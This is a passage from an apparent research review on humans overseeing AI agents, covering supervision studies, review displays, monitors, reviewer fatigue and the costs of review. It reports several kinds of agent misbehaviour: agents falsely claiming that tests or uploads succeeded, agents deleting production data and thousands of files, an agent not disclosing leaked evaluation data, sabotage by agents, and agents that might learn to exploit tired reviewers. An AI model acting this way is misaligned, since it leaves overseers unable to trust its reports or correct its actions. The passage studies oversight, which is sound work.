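Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. They did better when supervising on ten patterns, the same on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports improvement on 14 of 16 tasks, but its figures show that four of those were ties at 100%. Only about a dozen people encountered each pattern in each condition, so the results for single patterns are rough.

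The average also gives supervisors credit for the agent's own choices. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Splitting the results in the same way gives a different picture:

| Patterns | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
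| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

If Operator behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors added little on the first 11 patterns, because they mostly just had to leave a good decision unchanged. On the five where they had to make the decision themselves, they did better than people working alone but still gave in to the manipulation nearly half the time.

Supervisors could avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them, but every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the results can't show how often such cautious supervisors would interrupt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

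Supervising an agent also reduced people's attention. People said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The gap is small, but the interviews suggest a reason. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, and two checked only the tab it had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but later returned to the website and realised they might be too small. Tang and colleagues call this narrow focus attentional tunnelling.

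Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) explores redesigned displays of an agent's steps, which might make errors easier to locate. The recordings were also limited because participants could not take over from the agent or lose any money.

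### More to see and more to check

Programmers resolved 39% of silent defects, which is between the lowest and highest catch rates at permission prompts (14% and 66%). These figures don't establish which kind of review works better, because none of the studies tested people on the same errors at different points. It is more useful to compare what people can see at each point.

To a reviewer at the refund shop's approval gate, the duplicate refund for the cracked kettle looks like any other. An auditor checking the week's refunds on Friday could sort them by order number and see both payments together. A supervisor watching the agent work might notice that it never opened the order history. Someone who approves only the agent's plan would see neither of these signs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person approving a high-level plan can't catch an error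 in the details of a later action. For example, a reviewer could rightly approve a plan to refund customers whose kettles arrived cracked, and the agent could then enter $840 instead of $84.

Watching an agent work can also reveal problems that nobody could have listed in advance. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people stepped in when an agent got stuck or ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. They also stepped in when they saw it go against a preference they hadn't thought to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. A test that uses only seeded errors would not measure this benefit.

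The drawback is the amount of material to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly code grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Nobody can read that much code closely every week, so the developer has to decide what to test. Most of the failures in the 36-person study happened when programmers were deciding what to test, even though they had only one function to check.

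An agent's report of its own work is too unreliable to replace checking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and used a language model to identify 16,118 breakdowns, or points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of these breakdowns, the agent had misreported what it did, for example by saying that an upload or a test had succeeded when it hadn't.

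In 91.5% of the cases where the log showed a fix, the agent made it only after the developer complained, and in 3% it corrected itself without prompting. Developers clearly find errors during ordinary work, but the researchers could count only the errors that developers noticed and mentioned, so these figures don't show what share of all errors developers catch.

The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the difficulty of the task and the time available, and stepped back as they gained confidence in the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Stepping back therefore need not mean giving up control, though such data can't show whether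 users interrupt at the right moments.

### When the harm comes before the review

A person watching an agent can be too slow to stop it. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misunderstood a routine task and deleted a rental software company's live data and backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage. Even an attentive supervisor could have spent that long working out what the agent was doing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

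Most errors in coding are less serious. In the 20,574 sessions, 90.5% of breakdowns only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven breakdowns, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, and 5 of those affected something outside the project. The exact shares are uncertain because the language model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a developer can usually change code before anyone relies on it.

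Errors are harder to undo when an agent's work reaches the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a system can leave outside consequences in place. A company can recover a deleted customer list from a backup, but it can't unsend an email to everyone on the list. Many companies seem to limit how long their agents work alone, whether or not for this reason. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

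Approval in advance is one safeguard for such actions. Another is staged execution, in which an agent prepares an action without completing it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this where the task permits it. The shop could let the agent prepare refunds all day and hold the payments until an auditor had checked the whole list that evening. The auditor would see both kettle refunds together before the second was paid, but every customer would wait longer for their money.

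## Which changes to the review process help people catch more?

In experiments, people caught more of an AI system's errors when they got a timely warning or saw the evidence for themselves. Tidier accounts of what an agent did mostly made people faster or more confident. Long-term remedies, such as rotating reviewers between tasks, have barely been tested on people who review agents.

### A checklist added to a long log

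*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and logs every step in text and screenshots.

In the opening study, people gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a child's price it couldn't find. Only three people noticed. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive.

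The researchers then made three shorter displays of the agent's finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used all three.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
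|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Written summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the refund shop, "read complaint, look up order, propose refund" also looks reasonable, and those steps would look the same for a correct refund and for the duplicate kettle refund.

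For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation

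J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

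| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

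Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, because the number of correct answers people rejected fell from two to none. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, with each display.

A study of 12 people can show what confuses users and which designs deserve a larger test, but it is too small to show that a display makes no difference. If all 12 use both displays, the study has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when that effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The 54% catch rate could be from about 35% to 72%, and that range treats all 24 judgements as independent, although each person made two.

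The speed result is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero. The result covers only the errors that people caught, so the two averages may come from different people and different tasks. The statistical evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger, but the rise has a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. If the refund agent reported "no earlier refund" without opening the order history, a tick beside those words would make the duplicate refund more convincing.

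Checks that don't rely on what the agent says might bring reviewers' confidence closer to their accuracy. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 software engineering students judged whether updates to an agent had preserved its earlier behaviour. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy fell from 19 to 8 percentage points when they saw the results of automatic tests of that behaviour beside the changes.

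A company that wants to test its own approval screen could copy the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied agents' actions on one of four screens. Two screens contained the same facts, one listing them in order of time and the other organising them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the arrangement. For the kettle, a time-ordered screen would list an $84 refund on Tuesday and another today. A screen organised by consequences would display a warning that the new payment brings the total refunded on an $84 order to $168.

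### Fewer problems or better correction?

A change to the process can reduce harm even if reviewers get no better at stopping bad actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. Forty-eight people tried them on live websites.

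Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies based on planning. But people using those strategies did not improve as much at stepping in successfully once such an action became visible. Interviews suggested that, besides having the controls, people had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

Suppose agreeing on a plan cuts the refund shop's bad proposals from 20 a week to 10, and the reviewer still catches 70%. Three bad refunds get through each week instead of six. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 85% on the original 20 would give the same result. Both changes save the shop the same amount of money, but only raising the catch rate makes the reviewer better at stopping a bad refund that the plan didn't anticipate. A test should therefore report how many bad actions the agent proposed as well as how many the reviewer stopped.

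Planning a particular task with an agent also differs from writing general rules in advance. In the permission study, less overreach was blocked when people wrote general rules in advance.

### Tools that select decisions and attach evidence

An agent on a long task may make hundreds of choices, but only a few need a person's attention. A monitoring tool can read the log, pick out those choices and link each one to the evidence. Asking the agent itself to do this would be risky, since 90% of failed runs in tests of computer-use agents described in *CURA* (2026) still ended with a claim of success.

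Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test such monitors on software work. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted conditions from a task's instructions, and the monitor had to find what the code did that the instructions no longer specified.
- **Silent changes.** They altered what a program did in ways that its existing tests didn't detect, and the monitor had to find the changes.
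- **Real sessions.** They took logs of people working with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

The researchers also built a tool that organises the log before the monitor, a language model, reads it. An ordinary program, with no language model, splits the log into pieces and records where each came from. It then groups each request with the agent's action and the response that followed, and links related groups. The monitor reads the organised log and reports the decisions a person should check.

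Eight models served as monitors. In the real sessions, they cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence an average of 51% of the time when given the raw log and 56% when given the organised version. All eight improved. The tool helped more with long logs. In the longest third of the sessions, the average for three of the models rose from 42% to 53%.

These results come from models alone. People checked the benchmark's answers, but the benchmark did not test whether a monitor helps reviewers catch more errors. Sun and colleagues added five demonstrations with the coding agent Codex. In one, the monitor revealed that data reserved for checking a model had leaked into its training, which explained an apparent improvement. Without the monitor, Codex had not disclosed the problem. This shows that the monitor can uncover a useful fact, but five chosen cases can't show how often it would.

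Even the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39% of the real sessions. A reviewer who looked only at flagged decisions would probably miss most of the problems in those sessions. People in the prescribing experiment made a similar mistake by treating the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

### Combining human and AI judgements

If people and AI make different mistakes, a company could let an AI decide the cases it is sure of and ask a person about the rest. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this idea on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. More than 420 people without specialist training answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

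On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. That gain could easily be chance. If the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this size would have detected it only 5.4% of the time.

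Even perfect selection would have raised accuracy only to about 78%, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

The deception questions are the closest to agent review. On 64 questions from a collection about sabotage by AI agents, the AI was right 58% of the time and people 42%. But people tended to spot warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI tended to find sabotage hidden in routine operations. A better way of choosing whether a person or the AI decides might use this difference.

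Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from adopting the AI's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

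An earlier experiment on a single task was more successful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI system that checks facts with a search engine. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, the system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed.

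On the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the system's search results and selected quotations without its verdict raised it to 91.3%. Showing people the verdict and a confidence score led them to rely on the system too much.

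For the refund shop, this suggests showing reviewers the order history and the relevant line of the policy, without a label such as "AI recommends approval". But the benefit may not last. As people in the fact-checking experiments gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the displays that pushed people most towards the system's answer made them less accurate.

### Protecting reviewers' skills

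Better screens will help less if reviewers gradually lose the ability to judge what they see. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes this ability, and that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers may train the next version of an agent on people's careless approvals, which rewards confident, easily skimmed output that people check even less.

This loop is the most serious part of the argument, because the agent would learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses even if nobody intended it. It is also the most speculative part, because it depends on developers training on those approvals without comparing them with an independent measure of quality, such as the results of seeded errors.

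Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies of six kinds:

- **Deliberate friction.** Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or explain what an approval assumes.
- **Better use of attention.** Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and people review related actions together.
- **Monitoring of reviewers.** The company plants known errors and watches for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
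- **Training.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Scheduling.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
- **Roles.** Reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no targets for volume.

The two new monitoring ideas are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may game any measure that becomes a target.

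One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that skills will decline. Another objection is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. The paper replies that explanations help only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them, and the misplaced confidence found in the Microsoft study is some evidence for this.

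The paper includes no experiment on people who review agents, and the evidence for its remedies comes mostly from other kinds of work. Breaks helped people watching for rare signals, and adding targets helped students searching for letters. Yu and colleagues found that code reviewers approved more over time, but didn't measure their skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, notes that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and describes that evidence as useful mainly for identifying mechanisms.

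The refund shop could test the skill-erosion argument directly by having half its reviewers, chosen at random, handle some complaints themselves each week while the others only reviewed. After six months, it could compare how many seeded errors each group caught. If the argument is right, the reviewers who had kept handling complaints should catch more.

### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the best-supported remedies first. Experiments in which people judged an agent's work count for more, but a large, well-controlled test on another task can outrank a weak one on agents.

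| Remedy | Best test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts when output looks suspicious | 303 people using compromised agents, with warnings assigned at random | Reports of a problem rose from 8.6% to 25% |
| Evidence without the AI's verdict | Fact-checking of 1,918 sentences | Combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, but the benefit faded with practice |
| Sending an AI's doubtful cases to people | The same fact-checking task, and 952 questions on varied subjects | Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on fact-checking and by an unreliable 0.4 on the varied questions |
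| Telling reviewers what they missed | 36 programmers, with no comparison group | Silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51% |
| Planning with the agent | 48 people on live websites | Fewer problem actions, without an equally strong gain in correcting them |
| Checklist linked to the log | 12 people | The same number of errors caught |
| Monitors that select decisions | Eight AI models | No measurement of people's catch rate |
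| Breaks, rotation and unaided practice | No test on agent reviewers | Unknown |

Alerts come first because the experiment involved agents and assigned the warnings at random. But alerts depend on software that detects suspicious-looking actions, so a duplicate refund that looks ordinary might not trigger one.

Telling reviewers what they missed may deserve a higher ranking among these changes. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved more than people did with any redesigned display, though practice may explain part of the gain. A company that already plants errors to test its reviewers could easily find out how much the feedback itself helps by giving it to a random half of them.

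Showing reviewers the order history is the obvious first change to help them catch the duplicate kettle refund. The shop would still have to test whether they read it, since many players of the browser game apparently ignored the log above the prompt.

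## What does review cost, and can more of it make an agent less safe?

Checking all 1,000 refunds costs the refund shop about $1,900 a week, which is worthwhile only if the reviewer prevents more than that in losses. More review can also make the agent less safe, at least in theory, because cases wait longer and the reviewer gets tired.

### Four costs

| Cost | In the refund shop, each week |
|---|---|
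| Reviewer time | 1,000 reviews at 2 minutes each and $45 an hour: $1,500 |
| Rework after wrong rejections | 49 good refunds handled again at $8 each: $392 |
| Delay | Customers wait longer for their money |
| Losses from missed bad actions | 6 bad refunds go out |

Reviewer time and rework are the easiest review costs to estimate. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software work by agents, calculates the human cost from these two alone. It multiplies the number of review checkpoints by the time each one takes and by the reviewer's full hourly cost, which is more than the wage. It then adds the expected hours of human rework at the same rate. It counts the agent's own retries as model spending, which can vary a lot between runs.

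Missed bad actions may be the largest cost. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, even though the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. These results depend on what Herbold assumed a bug would cost, although the scenarios covered a range of prices.

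### When review pays for itself

Without review, all 20 bad refunds would go out. The reviewer stops 14 of them, so review pays for itself if those 14 would have lost the shop more than the $1,892 it spends on reviewer time and rework:

break-even loss = (reviewer time + rework) ÷ bad actions caught

This comes to about $135 per bad refund. The threshold would be about $315 if the reviewer caught only 6 of the 20, and about $630 if the reviewer matched the catch rate of Anthropic's testers and caught about 3.

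A duplicate refund for the $84 kettle is well below all three thresholds. If every bad refund were like it, the shop would spend $1,892 on review to save $1,176. But suppose 4 of the 20 bad refunds go to fraudsters and lead to further claims, so each eventually costs the shop $1,000. A reviewer who catches those 4 and 10 of the duplicates saves $4,840, while one who catches 14 duplicates and misses the fraud saves $1,176. Both catch 70% of the bad refunds, but only the first saves more than the review costs.

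Review is also harder to justify when the agent makes fewer mistakes. If only 5 of the 1,000 refunds were bad, the same reviewer would catch three or four, and the threshold would rise to about $540.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human code review already costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and automatic reviewers leave fewer and fewer errors for them to find. The break-even loss rises as developers catch fewer errors, but catching a few very expensive ones could still justify the cost. The argument therefore also depends on how much damage the remaining errors would do.

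### How long to spend on each case

A company can also shorten its reviews instead of dropping them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/T), where T is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking therefore find the most. Leaving wrong rejections aside, the best checking time is:

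best review time = T × ln(chance of an error ÷ threshold)

threshold = T × cost of a minute of review ÷ extra cost of missing an error instead of catching it

Checking isn't worth the time if the chance of an error is below a threshold. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it causes 600 minutes of later work. The threshold is therefore 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is that low, a company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

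The refund reviewer finds 70% of bad refunds in two minutes, so T is about 1.7 minutes. Two minutes is the best review length if missing a bad refund costs about $208 more than catching it. With that cost difference, the threshold is 0.6%, which is also the share of all refunds that are bad and get through review (6 in 1,000).

This follows from Lijo's model, in which someone who checks for the best length of time always lets errors through at the threshold rate, however good the AI is, until the AI is good enough not to need checking. If the agent's bad refunds fell from 20 to 10, the shop would minimise its costs by cutting each review to about 51 seconds. That would save about 19 hours of labour a week, but 6 bad refunds would still go out.

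Trusting an AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. In the same example, a person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. A person who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking figures in short business briefs. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment supports the model's logic, but it included no people.

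### How long a case waits

The cost of delay depends on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose one reviewer takes 5 minutes per case on average, and both the arrivals and the review times are random. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

average wait = [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(1 + v) ÷ 2] × average review time

Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v, the variability of review times, is their variance divided by the square of their average. For the random review times that queueing models usually assume, v is 1. At 10 cases an hour the reviewer is busy for 50 minutes of every 60, so u is 0.833 and the average wait is 5 × 1 × 5, or 25 minutes.

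| Cases per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes |

When cases arrive at 11 an hour instead of 10, the wait for review more than doubles. At 12 an hour, the queue grows indefinitely.

Waits are longer when the time per case varies. If every case took exactly 5 minutes, v would be 0 and all the waits in the table would halve. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can lengthen a queue even when it saves time on the average task. In their example, tasks done by hand average an hour, with little variation. With AI they average 51 minutes, because most drafts need only half an hour of checking but a few contain errors that later take a long time to repair. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 with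 AI. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive more often than about three every four hours, because the saving in average time then outweighs the added variation.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into AI agents, gives the formula for more than one reviewer. With two people sharing the 10 cases an hour, the average wait drops from 25 minutes to about one, but each reviewer is then busy only 42% of the time.

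The refund shop's reviews take about 33 hours a week, so even a single reviewer working 40 hours would be busy only 83% of the time. If complaints arrived at random during those hours, they would wait about 10 minutes on average. But the shop would pay for all 40 hours, or $1,800, which would raise the break-even loss from $135 to about $157.

A ten-minute wait for review matters a great deal if an agent has found an intruder in a computer network or someone has to stop a payment before it clears, but hardly at all for a refund. *SARC* describes escalation as too slow whenever the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone, and it requires the software to reject the action if nobody answers in time. In its worked example, a manager has ten minutes to respond to purchases of €50,000 or more.

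With one reviewer and 10 cases an hour, about 60% of cases wait longer than ten minutes. A ten-minute deadline would therefore block many sound purchases that nobody had looked at. Approving purchases by default at the deadline would be worse, because they would go through unreviewed whenever the reviewer was busy.

### When a busy reviewer should check less

So far, the cost of a minute of review has included only the reviewer's pay. When cases are queued, that minute also delays every case behind the one under review. Bartolucci and Vivo add this delay to the cost of a minute, which raises the threshold in the formula for the best review time. A busy reviewer should then let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest.

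The cost of delay depends on the length of the queue, which depends on how long reviews take. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a point where queue length and review time are consistent with each other. They compare two workflows in which tasks arrive at the same rate, but risky drafts are more common in the second.

| | Fewer risky drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
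| Risk below which nobody checks the draft | 11% | 33% |
| Time spent on a draft with a 30% risk | 31 minutes | None |
| Time spent on a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

The last two rows follow from the formula. The formula also implies that every draft the reviewer checks has a remaining risk equal to the threshold. A draft that passes review is therefore about three times as likely to contain an error in the second workflow as in the first.

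These reviewers are making the best use of limited time, given the model's penalties for delay and errors, rather than being tired or careless. The model's numbers are illustrative, and no one has tested whether people follow this rule. Still, the model is a good reason to measure catch rates during busy periods as well as quiet ones. If the catch rate drops when the queue is long, hiring another reviewer may do more good than telling people to be careful.

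### When the AI becomes less reliable

Many companies let an AI decide routine cases and send only the risky ones to people. Wang and Rachev (2026) examine how this cut-off should change when the AI's reliability drifts, for example because fraudsters have changed their methods, in *Operating Imperfect AI*. Their rule is to send a case to a person when the expected cost of letting the AI decide is at least the reviewer's fee plus the cost of the delay caused by review.

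Fewer cases should go to people as the backlog grows, because escalation becomes less worthwhile, and more should go to them when the AI is less reliable, because automatic decisions are riskier. An unreliable AI also means a longer queue in the near future, so the second result relies on Wang and Rachev's assumption that the immediate risk of errors outweighs the effect of that longer queue.

A simulated content moderation service received 10 posts a minute and had five reviewers. Occasionally the AI became unreliable, and the penalty for its errors doubled.

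| Rule for escalation | Average cost | Posts with reviewers, on average | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed cut-off | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Adjusts to the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Adjusts to backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Nearly all of the saving came from adjusting to the backlog. Adjusting to reliability as well saved little more money but nearly halved the severe errors.

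The fixed rule looks like a weak baseline, though. The five reviewers had almost nothing to do, with an average of 0.22 posts waiting or under review. A fixed cut-off that sent them more work would probably have done much better. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, but five people at 1.2 each could handle only 6. The comparison between the two flexible rules is more informative than the headline saving of 55%.

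Wang and Rachev also identify a limit that no rule can overcome. If the cases that are too risky to automate take more time on average than the reviewers have, the queue grows forever or unsafe cases go through. Even below that limit, a temporary surge in cases can cause delays that outlast it. Suppose a reviewer can handle 480 cases a week, and 300 need a person in a normal week but 900 in one week out of five, when the AI is unreliable. The average of 420 is within capacity, but each bad week adds a backlog of 420 cases, which takes more than two normal weeks to clear.

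### When more review lets more danger through

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right. In the fatigue model from *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan assumes that they get worse with every case beyond a certain number:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability drops below 1. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th, and stays there.

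Turan applied this to the 125 test actions, counting the 83 that weren't safe as dangerous. The automatic guard escalated every action whose risk score reached a cut-off. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or a tired reviewer approved it. Turan then varied the cut-off to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
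|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, while escalating 80 lets through about 35. The extra 45 reviews catch some dangerous actions that the guard would have allowed, but they also use up the reviewer's attention, so the reviewer approves more of the other dangerous actions.

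**The fatigue curve is an assumption that nobody has measured.** Turan acknowledges this and describes the result as a direct consequence of that assumption. If the reviewer's reliability stayed the same all day, escalating everything would never let more danger through, even if that reliability were only 20%. Reviewers in the model also take no breaks and never make a mistake while fresh, whereas people asked to approve every action in the permission study blocked only 60% of the bad ones. At most, the model shows that extra review would be harmful if people tired this quickly.

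The idea came from earlier work with a different curve. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assumed that people improve as they warm up, then decline. They trained a system to divide image-labelling tasks between an AI and a person, taking into account how much the person had already done. The people in this study were also simulated. Across four sets of images, the system scored about 1 to 3 points higher than the best rival method on a 100-point measure of accuracy across different divisions of work. Dividing the work was more accurate than leaving it all to the AI or the person when the person tired, but not when the person stayed accurate throughout.

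### How fast do people really tire?

Measurements from other fields mostly show reliability falling much more slowly than in Turan's model, where it drops by 80 points over 40 reviews. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review of radiologists' evening and night work, describes research in which errors occurred, on average, about nine hours into a shift. For X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, serious discrepancies were only slightly more common overnight than during the day (0.14% against 0.13%). The review notes that studies of after-hours errors disagree. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, wrote that little was known about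 how radiologists' performance changes during a session. For agent review, the best figures still come from Anthropic's trial, where the decline could partly reflect differences between testers.

Even a slight decline in the reviewer's accuracy can matter if the extra reviews rarely catch anything. Suppose the refund reviewer handles 200 refunds a day, of which 4 are bad. By the middle of the day, about 2 of the bad ones are still to come. Reviewing a refund at that point has a small chance of catching a bad one, but it leaves the reviewer slightly more tired for those 2.

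If the catch rate fell as fast as in the mammogram study, by 0.12 percentage points per case, one more review would mean about 0.0024 fewer catches later in the day. Reviewing an average refund, with a 2% chance of being bad, gains 0.014 catches (0.02 × 0.7), nearly six times as many. Only refunds with less than about a 0.34% chance of being bad would be better left unreviewed. Skipping reviews at random would therefore let more bad refunds through, but if the shop could reliably identify the very safest refunds, skipping those might make it slightly safer and save money.

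The benefit of escalating less therefore depends on both reviewer fatigue and how well the guard sorts cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that targeted escalation caught more covert misbehaviour by agents than oversight of everything did, but this is a single result. The guide also warns that when nearly all actions are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can fill the reviewers' queue.

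### Finding the best escalation rate

An organisation can't take its escalation rate from any of these models, because the answer depends on its own reviewers, agent and losses. It would need to collect:

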